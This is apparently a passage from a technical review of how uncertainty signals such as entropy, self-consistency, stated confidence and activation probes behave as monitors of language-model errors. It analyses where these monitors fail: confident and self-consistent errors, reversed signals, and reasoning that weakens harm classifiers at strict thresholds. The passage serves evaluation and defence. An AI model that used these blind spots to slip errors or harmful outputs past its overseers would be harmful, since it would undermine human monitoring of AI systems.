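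The exception on RAGTruth was a probe that measures how much the model's activations vary across ten sampled answers. It scored 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluBench, though the discussion in *PARALLAX* does not mention the RAGTruth result. On TruthfulQA it scored 0.27, because Llama's activations varied little when it repeated a popular myth.

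## When the same signal means the opposite

Anyone who sends a model's uncertain cases for a second look assumes that, in every setting, a second look helps more when the model is less sure. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, published in May 2026, tests a version of this assumption on agents that work through tasks step by step. The signal in these experiments determines when an agent gets extra computation before it acts, so it is meant to predict how much that computation will help, not to detect harm. The results are relevant to safety monitors only by analogy, in that some systems use an uncertainty score to decide which cases to escalate.

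### Benefit from extra computation

At each step, the agent's language model proposes an action. The system can carry out that action at once or first search for a better one. In four of the six test environments, the search takes the model's top five candidates, simulates each one five times for three steps, and picks the one with the highest average score. In the coding environment, the search writes three programs and runs the first that passes the supplied tests. With the model Qwen3-4B, searching at every step used 2 to 18 times as many tokens. Developers therefore add a gate, a rule that starts the search only where it seems worthwhile.

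Most gates start the search when the model is uncertain. A common measure is token entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more options. The researchers compared entropy with the utility of the search:

U(s) = E[R | the search's action] − E[R | the model's own action],

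where s is the agent's state at that step and R is the total reward for the task. If the model's own action leads to success 40% of the time and the search's choice does so 55% of the time, the utility is 0.15. If the search picks an action that succeeds only 30% of the time, the utility is −0.10. An uncertain model may be about to fail while the utility is zero, because the search finds nothing better.

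The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between entropy and utility. It is +1 if utility always rises with entropy, −1 if utility always falls as entropy rises, and 0 if there is no overall trend in either direction.

| Environment | Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | questions that need several Wikipedia passages | −0.327 | +0.184 | −0.346 |
| FEVER | checking claims against Wikipedia | −0.119 | −0.156 | +0.428 |
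| TWExpress | household tasks in a text game | −0.290 | no usable data | no usable data |
| Plancraft | crafting items from recipes | −0.016 | no usable data | −0.176 |
| WebShop | buying a product that fits a description | +0.133 | +0.335 | +0.287 |
| APPS | programming problems | +0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |

WebShop is the only benchmark where the correlation has the same sign for all three models. On FEVER, the correlation is −0.156 with Phi and +0.428 with Llama. Each figure is based on more than 800 states, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even allowing for the similarity between states from one task. Differences in the scale of entropy between models can't explain it either, because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks.

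Some of the smaller values are less certain. The main results give −0.024 for Phi on APPS and −0.176 for Llama on Plancraft, but an appendix gives −0.129 and −0.041. The main results also show 0.000 for the three cells that have no usable data because entropy took at most two values or the search never won.

The search can also help when the correlation is negative. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the correlation is −0.327, yet searching at every step raised the success rate from 49% to 97%. The negative correlation means that the search helps less at high entropy than at low entropy.

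### The two-source model

The researchers explain the changes of sign by supposing that high entropy has two sources. In "decision-difficult" states, the agent has several workable options, such as different ways to write a program, and the search can compare them. In "intervention-unsuitable" states, the agent lacks evidence or has been misled, and every simulation starts from the same incomplete or misleading information. Higher entropy therefore means more benefit from the search in decision-difficult states and less in intervention-unsuitable ones.

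In the model's simplest form, utility is +βH in a difficult state and −αH in an unsuitable one, where H is entropy and α and β are positive. If a share p of the states is unsuitable, the average utility at entropy H is

p(−αH) + (1 − p)βH = [β − (α + β)p]H.

The bracket is the slope an evaluator sees when both kinds of state are mixed. It is zero when (α + β)p = β, so the sign flips at

p* = β/(α + β).

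With α = 0.3 and β = 0.6, the effect of entropy on average utility changes sign when 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, of the states are unsuitable. Each extra unit of entropy raises average utility by 0.15 if half the states are unsuitable, and lowers it by 0.12 if 80% are. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, with the kind of state as the hidden variable.

The share p depends on the model as well as the task. A page of search results may be enough for a model that already knows the subject but useless to one that doesn't. If 80% of FEVER states were unsuitable for Phi and 50% for Llama, the example's slopes would have opposite signs, as the measured correlations do. No gate based on entropy alone can be safe in every setting, because two states with the same entropy can have opposite utilities and the gate has to treat them alike.

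The formula for p* holds only if the share of unsuitable states is the same at every level of entropy. Suppose half of all states have entropy 1 and half have entropy 2, and 50% of the first group and 80% of the second are unsuitable. Overall, 65% are unsuitable, which is just under the two-thirds threshold, so the formula predicts that average utility rises slightly with entropy. But it falls from +0.15 at entropy 1 to −0.24 at entropy 2.

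Taken literally, the equations also imply that average utility has the same sign as the slope, so searching at every step should reduce success wherever the correlation is negative. In Qwen's results, TWExpress has a correlation of −0.290, but searching at every step raised success from 67.5% to 99.3%. HotpotQA improved even more. Only Plancraft got worse, from 29.8% to 22.8%, and its correlation is almost exactly zero.

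The researchers say their equations describe only the direction of each slope, and adding a constant to each would remove the conflict. However, their proof that entropy alone can't be a safe guide uses the equations without constants, in which the search does lower the reward in unsuitable states.

A more fundamental problem is that the model is hard to test. The researchers define an unsuitable state by its negative slope, whatever the cause, and don't measure p directly, so any observed sign can be explained afterwards by a suitable value of p. Testing the explanation requires an experiment in which the predicted direction is fixed beforehand, and the researchers ran one on HotpotQA.

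### Learning the sign from random trials

A developer doesn't need to know why the sign changes in order to learn it from data. The researchers' own gate, DIAL (Direction-Informed Adaptive Learning), does this separately for each pair of environment and model:

1. The agent works through 50 tasks. At each step, a virtual coin toss decides whether to run the search.
2. When the search runs, the system copies the agent's situation and simulates both the search's action and the model's own action from the same point. It records 1 if the search's action scores higher and 0 otherwise.
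3. The system describes each state with a few features, including entropy, the number of steps taken, the amount of evidence collected and the number of available actions. A language model proposes five more features for the task.
4. A logistic regression predicts the recorded 1s and 0s. A penalty on the size of the weights sets those of unhelpful features to zero, and the remaining weights can be positive or negative.

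In use, the gate starts the search when the predicted probability of a win exceeds a threshold. The gate itself takes almost no computation because it makes no extra calls to a language model.

The coin toss matters most because collecting data only when the model was uncertain would build the assumption under test into the data. The system would see few confident states and couldn't learn whether the search helps more there.

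*Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* reports that DIAL had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations of environment and model, compared with six gates that use a fixed rule. On HotpotQA with Qwen, it reached 95.2% and used 8.0 times as many tokens as an agent that never searched. Two other gates, CaTS and AUQ, search more when confidence is low, which should be the wrong direction on this task, but CaTS still reached 93.2% and AUQ 95.0%. Both used nearly as many tokens as an agent that searched at every step, so they probably searched so often that the direction hardly mattered.

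Using the signal in the wrong direction did more damage on FEVER. With Qwen, CATTS, a gate that searches when sampled actions disagree, succeeded on 32.2% of tasks, compared with 37.0% for an agent that never searched and 49.8% for DIAL.

To isolate the role of the sign, the researchers reversed every weight in DIAL's fitted gate for Qwen.

| Environment | Never searches | DIAL | DIAL with reversed weights | Change from reversal |
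|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 49.0% | 95.2% | 58.2% | −37.0 |
| FEVER | 37.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% | −36.8 |
| WebShop | 7.2% | 43.8% | 20.6% | −23.2 |
| APPS | 60.5% | 73.0% | 70.5% | −2.5 |
| TWExpress | 67.5% | 99.0% | 96.2% | −2.8 |
| Plancraft | 29.8% | 23.3% | 20.5% | −2.8 |

Reversing the gate lowered success by 23 to 37 points in three environments and by less than 3 points in the others. Of the three environments with large drops, only FEVER had a result worse than that of an agent that never searches, although the researchers describe a gate with the wrong sign as worse than no gate. On HotpotQA and WebShop, the reversed gate lost most of the benefit of searching without falling below that baseline.

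The test also reverses signals other than entropy. On HotpotQA and FEVER, the strongest single predictor of benefit was the number of steps taken, and on WebShop it was the number of available actions. The large drops therefore show that the direction of the whole gate matters, but they provide little evidence about how much entropy contributes.

A more flexible gate doesn't protect against reading a signal in the wrong direction. On HotpotQA, a logistic gate and a small neural network both reached about 95% with the right direction. With the wrong direction, the logistic gate fell to 62.0% and the neural network to 45.3%, because a gate that ranks states more accurately is also better at selecting the wrong ones.

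The Plancraft results expose a weakness in DIAL's training labels. DIAL succeeded on 23.3% of tasks there, 6.5 points below an agent that never searched, although the researchers credit it with learning to hold back from searching. The label is 1 when the search's choice beats the model's own action in the simulations, and 0 otherwise. The model's own action is always one of the candidates, so the highest-scoring candidate can never score below it, and the labels can't record cases where searching does harm. Because the search picks the highest of five noisy averages, a candidate can also get a 1 by chance even if it would fail in the full task.

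### Does the explanation hold?

The HotpotQA experiment varied how much evidence the agent had. In one version, the agent could retrieve only a small set of passages. In another, the prompt already contained the passages needed for the answer. According to the two-source model, scarce evidence should create more unsuitable states and lower the correlation between entropy and utility, while plentiful evidence should raise it.

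| Evidence | Success without search | Correlation for entropy | Correlation for steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 44.0% | +0.119 | −0.608 |
| Unchanged | 49.0% | −0.041 | −0.494 |
| Supplied in the prompt | 82.0% | +0.311 | −0.147 |

Supplying the evidence raised the correlation, as the model predicts, but restricting it also raised the correlation, from −0.041 to +0.119, when the model predicts a fall. The researchers still count the experiment as causal support because the strongest predictor of benefit changes, from the number of steps when evidence is scarce to entropy when it is plentiful. The manipulation did cause that change, but this is a weaker prediction than a change in the sign of entropy's correlation, and it could hold even if the two-source model were wrong.

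The correlation in the unchanged condition is −0.041. It should match the −0.327 in the main results, since the task and the model are the same, but it doesn't, and the appendices don't explain why. If −0.327 is the right starting point, the correlation rises even more under restricted evidence, which contradicts the model more strongly.

Another appendix result fits the smaller figure better. When the researchers used entropy alone to predict benefit on held-out HotpotQA data, its AUROC was 0.50. For a yes-or-no outcome that is positive in a share q of cases, and a score without ties, Spearman's correlation ρ and AUROC are linked by

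AUROC = 0.5 + ρ/√(12q(1 − q)).

The square root is at most 1.73, so a correlation of −0.327 implies an AUROC of 0.31 or lower. A correlation of −0.041 implies an AUROC of about 0.48 if the search wins half the time. Ties in entropy or a different sample of states could explain some of the difference.

The researchers also predicted that entropy's correlation would fall during a task. As the agent gathers information it settles the decisions it can settle, and the uncertainty that remains increasingly comes from missing evidence. They split the steps of Qwen's tasks into an early and a late half:

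| Environment | Early | Late | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | −0.176 | −0.437 | −0.327 |
| WebShop | +0.285 | −0.006 | +0.133 |
| APPS | +0.102 | −0.144 | +0.317 |
| FEVER | +0.054 | +0.078 | −0.119 |
| TWExpress | +0.161 | +0.008 | −0.290 |

The correlation fell in four of the five environments, which supports the prediction. But in three of them, the correlation for all steps lies outside the range of the correlations for the two halves. On APPS, it is +0.317 for all steps, compared with +0.102 and −0.144 for the halves.

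Pooling can produce such a result. If early steps on APPS have both higher entropy and more to gain from a search than late steps, comparisons between the halves raise the overall correlation. The appendices don't discuss this possibility, and they don't rule out that the APPS figures come from different data. The two halves contain 489 states, but a separate check lists 439 for the same environment and model.

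On FEVER and TWExpress, the counts match, and the overall correlation is negative although both halves are positive. The negative sign almost certainly comes from comparing early steps with late ones, so entropy works partly as a stand-in for the number of steps taken, which is the stronger predictor in both environments. Of Qwen's three clearly negative correlations, only the one on HotpotQA survives the split. The researchers checked that task more closely and found correlations of −0.18, −0.46 and −0.42 in three groups of steps. They did not publish a similar split for Phi or Llama, so it is unclear whether the large difference between those models on FEVER has the same cause.

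Entropy's link with benefit varies between settings, and the reversed weights show that a gate's direction can determine whether it is useful. The two-source model is a plausible explanation, but in its one controlled test, the sign contradicted its prediction. The researchers also leave open whether the simulations' noise or short depth contributes to the reversals.

*Brief Is Better* (2026) measured a model's uncertainty about which software function to call before it did any reasoning. Average entropy was 0.506 on tasks where 32 tokens of reasoning helped and 0.634 where they hurt, so the confident cases benefited more, contrary to the usual assumption. But the two groups overlapped heavily, and using entropy to decide when to allow reasoning did no better, at best, than always allowing 32 tokens. Both approaches reached 64.0% accuracy. Entropy measured uncertainty about the function but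 not the difficulty of filling in its arguments, which was often where reasoning helped.

*LLMs for Game Theory* (2026) also traced high entropy to two sources, in a language model choosing moves on 500 game boards. Sometimes the model couldn't identify a good move, and sometimes several moves were about equally good. On average, moves with higher entropy were worse, which is the usual relationship. The equally good moves complicate the two-source model, which treats several workable options as a reason to search, because comparing equally good options gains nothing.

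### Agreement that points the wrong way on audio

Signals also reverse in error detection, which is closer to what a safety monitor does. Self-consistency, or agreement among a model's sampled answers, normally rises with accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a rank correlation of +0.31 between the two on 50 difficult science questions answered by GPT-4.1-mini.

Gemini's answers to the audio questions in UNO-Bench are an exception. Ghinassi and colleagues found that self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.4512 on these answers and 0.7236 on MiniCPM's answers to the same questions. When they fitted a logistic curve to 200 labelled audio questions, the slope was +2.65 for MiniCPM, so more agreement meant a higher chance of being right, but the slope for Gemini was negative (−0.56 in their table of slopes and −0.67 in the text).

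Self-consistency failed only on Gemini's answers to audio questions. It worked on Gemini's answers to visual questions, with an AUROC of 0.723. Scores based on the reasoning also fell below 0.5 on the audio questions, but they weight the same six votes, so they don't independently confirm the reversal.

The evidence that the signal reversed, rather than disappeared, is suggestive but not conclusive. After some of Gemini's audio answers were discarded using a near-random confidence score, accuracy on the rest averaged 0.835, so about five in six of its answers were right. With 1,000 questions and that error rate, the standard error of a chance-level AUROC is about 0.024. The measured AUROC of 0.451 is therefore about two standard errors below 0.5. The gap of 0.27 between the two models is far too large to be chance.

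Ghinassi and colleagues say the cause is how Gemini's audio answers are distributed. On 601 of the 1,000 questions, two or more groups of answers tied for the largest, compared with 123 for MiniCPM. This is hard to reconcile with Gemini's accuracy. If the answers were grouped correctly, at most one of the tied groups can be right, so picking one at random succeeds at most half the time. Even if Gemini answered all the other 399 questions correctly, its accuracy would be only about 70%.

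One likely explanation is that the language model used to sort the answers put some equivalent ones in different groups. That would make Gemini's answers look inconsistent when they agreed in substance, but it doesn't explain why the sign turned negative.

The measures that don't group answers support this reading. Semantic volume and radial dispersion, which use embeddings of the answers, scored 0.667 and 0.665 on the same audio questions. Two wordings of the same answer have similar embeddings, even if a sorting step has separated them. Among questions with the same level of agreement, semantic volume's score rose from 0.693 to 0.756 on a fixed set of test questions. These measures are not a universal replacement, because they scored near chance for MiniCPM on questions that combine audio and visual material. Ghinassi and colleagues advise checking agreement signals on a small labelled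 sample of each kind of input before using them to gate or escalate cases.

Confidence scores computed from token probabilities can also reverse. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tested one such score, self-certainty, on five models and four sets of difficult questions. It calculated AUROC separately for each question, by comparing right and wrong answers to that question, and then averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the averages. For one model, the averages were between 0.318 and 0.408 on all four sets. For the other four models, they ranged from 0.414 to 0.664.

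### Confident "yes" answers

The cause of a reversal is easier to see when the model has only two possible answers. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that takes an image as input and writes out its reasoning before it answers, on two benchmarks. The 1,000 questions from POPE are about whether a given object appears in a photograph, and the right answer to half of them is "no". HallusionBench supplied 951 questions about optical illusions, edited images and charts.

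Singal used answer entropy, the average entropy over the tokens of the final answer, to predict false positives. A false positive here is a wrong "yes" from the vision model, such as a claim to see a dog that isn't there. High entropy should indicate a false positive.

| What answer entropy has to separate | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "yes" from all other answers | 0.392 | 0.726 |
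| Wrong "yes" from correct "yes" | 0.492 | 0.662 |
| All errors from all correct answers | 0.554 | 0.602 |

On POPE, the signal is inverted for false positives. Singal attributes this to a bias in the model, which is more confident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", whether or not it is right. Every false positive is a "yes", but the answers it is compared with include many uncertain "no" answers, so a wrong "yes" tends to look safer than the average answer.

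The numbers bear this out. Singal's error and abstention rates imply about 400 correct "yes" answers and 345 "no" answers on POPE, alongside the 34 false positives. Entropy can't tell a wrong "yes" from a correct one, with an AUROC of 0.492. To bring the overall figure down to 0.392, it must have an AUROC of about 0.28 when it compares a wrong "yes" with a "no":

(400/745) × 0.492 + (345/745) × 0.28 ≈ 0.39.

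The same calculation for HallusionBench gives about 0.77. The wrong "yes" answers there were usually less certain than the "no" answers, so the bias seen on POPE either disappears or is outweighed. Singal attributes this to harder questions, which leave the model uncertain when it answers.

The POPE inversion is based on only 34 false positives. In that comparison, a chance-level AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, so 0.392 is roughly two standard errors below 0.5. The result for Gemini's audio answers is about as far below. The difference between POPE and HallusionBench is much better established.

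Pooling the two benchmarks produced another misleading figure. Among "yes" answers, entropy had an AUROC of 0.492 on POPE and 0.662 on HallusionBench, but 0.432 when Singal combined them. The signal isn't clearly inverted on either benchmark, even though the 95% confidence interval for the combined figure, 0.386 to 0.478, lies entirely below 0.5. About 54% of the combined pairs match a wrong "yes" from one benchmark with a correct "yes" from the other, and entropy must average an AUROC of about 0.28 on those pairs to produce the pooled result.

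Reasoning before the answer seems to be part of the problem. When Singal used answer entropy to separate wrong from correct "yes" answers on POPE, the AUROC was 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, and 0.492 for the reasoning version. Singal argues that the written reasoning settles the answer in advance, so the final token reflects little of any earlier doubt. This doesn't happen in every reasoning model, since answer entropy still reached an AUROC of 0.716 in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

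Entropy measured over the reasoning itself kept the expected direction in Qwen's reasoning version. For errors of all kinds, its AUROC was 0.636 on POPE and 0.768 on HallusionBench. For false positives, it was 0.526 and 0.768, so the signal did not invert on POPE but was of little use there. All the models had 8 or 9 billion parameters. Singal always took the most probable next token, so sampled answers might behave differently.

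Flipping the sign of answer entropy on POPE would raise its AUROC for false positives from 0.392 to 0.608, but lower its AUROC for errors in general from 0.554 to 0.446. The flipped monitor would catch more of the objects the model reports that aren't there, but miss more of the real objects it fails to see.

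## Monitors where the model is most confident

An uncertainty monitor sends the answers a model is least sure of to a person or a slower check. An error that the model makes with high confidence gets the same low uncertainty score as a confident correct answer, so the monitor lets it through. A stricter threshold would catch the error only by also escalating the correct answers at that confidence level. High-confidence answers are therefore a separate operating regime, and a monitor's overall AUROC is a poor predictor of how well it works there.

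*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports error rates for the answers in which models are most confident. The researchers gave six models about 1,270 questions, and each model attached a probability to the option it chose.

| Model | AUROC | Answers with probability 0.90 or more | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
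| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 877 | 15 (1.7%) |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 979 | 26 (2.7%) |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 199 | 6 (3.0%) |
| Clef | 0.865 | 832 | 28 (3.4%) |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 1,042 | 77 (7.4%) |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 1,017 | 110 (10.8%) |

Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but accepting every answer with a probability of at least 0.90 would let through 28 errors from Clef and 77 from Mercury Decide. Kev 4B has the lowest AUROC but would still let through fairly few errors, because it seldom gives such a high probability. As a result, someone would have to review more than 1,000 of its answers.

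Strong models make the high-confidence regime harder to study. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna made so few errors on one set of exam questions that the researchers could not tell whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Which signals can detect which errors

Token probability and agreement between samples measure different kinds of doubt. A model can give a false statement high probability but produce a different one each time, or it can repeat the same false statement while always giving it low probability. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) combines the two measures to sort errors into four types.

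| Type | Agreement between samples | Token probability | Signals that can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | low | high | agreement, judge |
| Entrenched | high | high | judge only |
| Confabulation | low | low | agreement, token probability, judge |
| Knotted | high | low | token probability, judge |

The judge is a language model that checks whether the answer is true. It can catch an entrenched error only if it doesn't make the same error itself, so Chauhan recommends a judge with independent training data.

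Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four sets of short factual questions. For each model and question set, Chauhan used the best agreement score and the best token-probability score to define the four cells. The first test covered wrong answers on which the judge and one of the other scores disagreed. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and Llama's agreement score fell in the entrenched and knotted cells, where the scheme predicts that agreement will miss errors.

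This support is weaker than it seems. The agreement score passes every error in those two cells by definition, so a disagreement there is always an error that the judge caught and agreement missed. The 72% therefore measures how useful the judge was, and it varies. On the TriviaQA question set, 40% of the same disagreements were confabulations, which agreement caught and the judge missed.

The second test used labels that don't depend on any monitor. Chauhan predicted that answers to unanswerable questions and to questions about popular subjects would be mostly entrenched, and that answers about obscure subjects would be mostly confabulations. The largest cell was the predicted one for all three models, but some of these results are also less informative than they look:

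- For unanswerable questions, the entrenched share was 62% with Llama and about 71% with the other two models. With those two, the chosen agreement score gave every response the same value, so only token probability sorted the answers.
- For popular subjects, the counts include correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and probable. Only Llama's answers differed clearly from its answers about moderately popular subjects, and there were just 45 questions.
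- For obscure subjects, 38% to 50% of answers were in the confabulation cell. GPT-4o and Gemini also had about 30% in the entrenched cell. Chauhan suggests that when the models don't know someone's occupation, they sometimes settle on a common answer such as "politician" and repeat it.

The taxonomy is a sound account of which signals can respond to an error, but these tests don't establish how common each type is.

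On the unanswerable questions, almost every signal failed. The models gave confident fabrications in 88% to 93% of cases. With GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the best judge reached only 0.528. One of the scores, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Its AUROC fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 on these questions. GPT-4o handled about 47 of the 500 questions acceptably, which gives a chance-level AUROC a standard error of 0.044, so P(True) was almost certainly inverted. Chauhan proposes recognising such questions and refusing them before any scoring.

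### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's most probable answer and 15 random samples, and called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same thing. As models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families grew larger, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, while other errors became much rarer.

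They then compared detectors on equal numbers of the two kinds of error. The table averages their results over four models and two question sets.

| Detector | AUROC on self-consistent errors | AUROC on other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Activation probe | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Activation probe plus a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

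Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It is zero when all the samples agree. Its failure here follows from the definition of the errors. A self-consistent error has zero entropy, so it can tie with a correct answer but never score higher. If a share q of the correct answers also have zero entropy, then

AUROC = q/2,

which can't exceed 0.5. An AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the correct answers had zero entropy too. (Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, so the entropy calculation must have differed a little from the test that defined the errors.) The low AUROC is therefore no sign that agreement misleads in general. The declines for the other detectors are more informative, because nothing in the definition forces them.

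The method in the last row of the table uses a second language model. The researchers fed it the first model's answer, trained another probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This helps because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A large second model from another family worked best, though even one with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC on one test from 0.825 to 0.845.

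Tan and colleagues left the cause of repeated errors open. Reasoning appears to be one contributor. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so the weights stayed the same in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. For a problem with n wrong answers, of which n_a gave the particular answer a, the chance that two of them match is

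C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Five wrong answers of "12" and one of "15" score 20/30, or 0.67, while six different wrong answers score 0. Reasoning raised the average score in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), with a median rise of 0.13. The rise was nearly as large when Althoubi included only problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which most answers were wrong fell from 37% to 14%, and majority voting showed no measurable loss overall. A monitor based on agreement would have fewer errors to catch, but a larger share of them would look like a consensus.

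A model can make confident errors even when it has the relevant knowledge. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly but got wrong under a differently worded prompt with the same meaning. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. General methods for reducing errors performed disproportionately badly on them, and a probe trained for such cases did 1% to 5% better. The gain is modest, but it suggests that a model's activations can hold information that its confidence doesn't reflect.

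### Stated confidence at the first mistake

Another approach is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had four models solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron kept problems that a model solved on only some attempts, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each of 2,017 flawed solutions. In a blind check of 30 solutions, a human agreed with Claude on 28.

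| Model | Confidence in the solution at the first wrong step | Average in error-free solutions | Drops of 10 points or more at the first wrong step | Such drops at matched correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Confidence in the wrong step itself was just as high, at 95.3% to 99.9%. With Llama, a visible drop in confidence was twice as likely at a mistake as at a correct step, so the signal carries some information, but more than 90% of mistakes showed no visible drop.

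The four models' stated confidence separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUROC of only 0.500 to 0.561. Theron computed the AUROC separately for each step number and then averaged, because late steps are faulty more often and pooling them with early ones could distort the result.

The models did respond to doubt from outside. When Theron replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10%, the models corrected the error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than with 95%. The same change at a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. With both effects at their largest, inserting doubt would help overall only if more than half of the warnings were right, and warnings based on the models' own confidence can't be that accurate.

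None of the four models has more than 15 billion parameters. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 frontier models and found that their stated confidence carries some information, but how much varies by subject. For GPT-5.4 on formal reasoning, the AUROC was 0.539, with a confidence interval from 0.452 to 0.631.

### Detecting an error and predicting its spread

A probe can detect errors that the model's stated confidence does not reveal and still be little help in deciding when to intervene. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) generated arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Some replacements were off by one, and others used the wrong unit or operation. They then trained linear probes on the activations of four models, one of which they tested with reasoning both on and off.

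They asked two questions of each probe:

- **Detection:** does it score a context with an inserted error above one without?
- **Failure prediction:** among contexts with an inserted error, does it give higher scores to those in which the error turns a correct final answer into a wrong one?

The best probes detected inserted errors with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. Their AUROC stayed above 0.91 for types of error left out of the training data, so they hadn't just memorised each type. The best signal computed from token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69. But when the same probes were used to predict failure, their AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53.

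The probe flagged 96% to 100% of the contexts with an inserted error, so its score could do little to distinguish the ones that would lead to a wrong answer. Stated confidence was no substitute, because models that had to give a number used only two values, one at each end of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

The failure result has three weaknesses. The inserted errors may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even without an inserted error, so relatively few answers could go from right to wrong. By the researchers' formula, the comparison group also includes problems the model would have failed anyway, so the test doesn't cleanly separate errors that spread from errors the model overcame. That distinction still matters for anyone who acts on an alarm. In the intervention tests, regenerating the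 corrupted step cut the alarm rate to between 32% and 39% without a matching gain in accuracy, and it made correct answers wrong almost as often as it corrected wrong ones.

### Why reasoning can weaken a strict classifier

A harm classifier held to a false positive rate of 1% operates in its own regime of extreme confidence, where its performance depends entirely on how harmful cases rank against the highest-scoring 1% of harmless ones. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama-3-8B to label text as safe or unsafe and tested it with and without written reasoning before the label. They used the probability of the "unsafe" label as the score and averaged the results over nine datasets.

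| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Accuracy rose because reasoning corrected many borderline decisions, but the remaining mistakes moved to the extremes of the probability scale. In one example, a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools began with a 9% probability of being unsafe. The reasoning then turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and by the end the probability was 99%.

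An invented example with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts produces similar rates. A false positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts above 0.5 | 200 | 150 |
| Harmful texts above 0.5 | 740 | 770 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 81% |
| Threshold that leaves ten false alarms | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Harmful texts above that threshold | 400 | 140 |

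With reasoning, far more than ten harmless texts score above 0.99. The threshold has to be set above most of those scores, which also puts it above the scores of most harmful texts.

This happens because harmless texts overtake harmful ones at the top of the ranking. Polarised scores alone would not cause it, since applying the same increasing function to every score leaves their order unchanged. Chegini and colleagues also plotted how the scores of false positives rose during the reasoning. That plot is weaker evidence than their detection rates, because a text counts as a false positive only if its score ends above 0.5.

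The effect was not universal. On CovidQA, a question set for hallucination detection, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's TPR at 1% FPR from 26.6% to 70.6%. The model's FPR there was already low, at 2.4% with the default threshold.

Averaging the classifier's scores with and without reasoning worked well. On hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, the average had a true positive rate of 58.0% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 51.8% without reasoning and 39.2% with it. Averaging also matched the accuracy of reasoning, but it requires running the classifier twice.

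Stated confidence performed poorly at a false positive rate of 1%. On safety classification, QwQ-32B's average true positive rate with stated confidence was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with reasoning, and it was zero on several datasets. With token probabilities, the average was 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with reasoning. Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers. If 3% of harmless texts share the top value, the operator can flag all of them or none, so no threshold gives a false positive rate of 1%.

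### Answering only when confident

Letting a classifier decline to answer dates back at least to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In selective classification, the system answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains, often by passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and lower coverage usually means higher accuracy on those cases.

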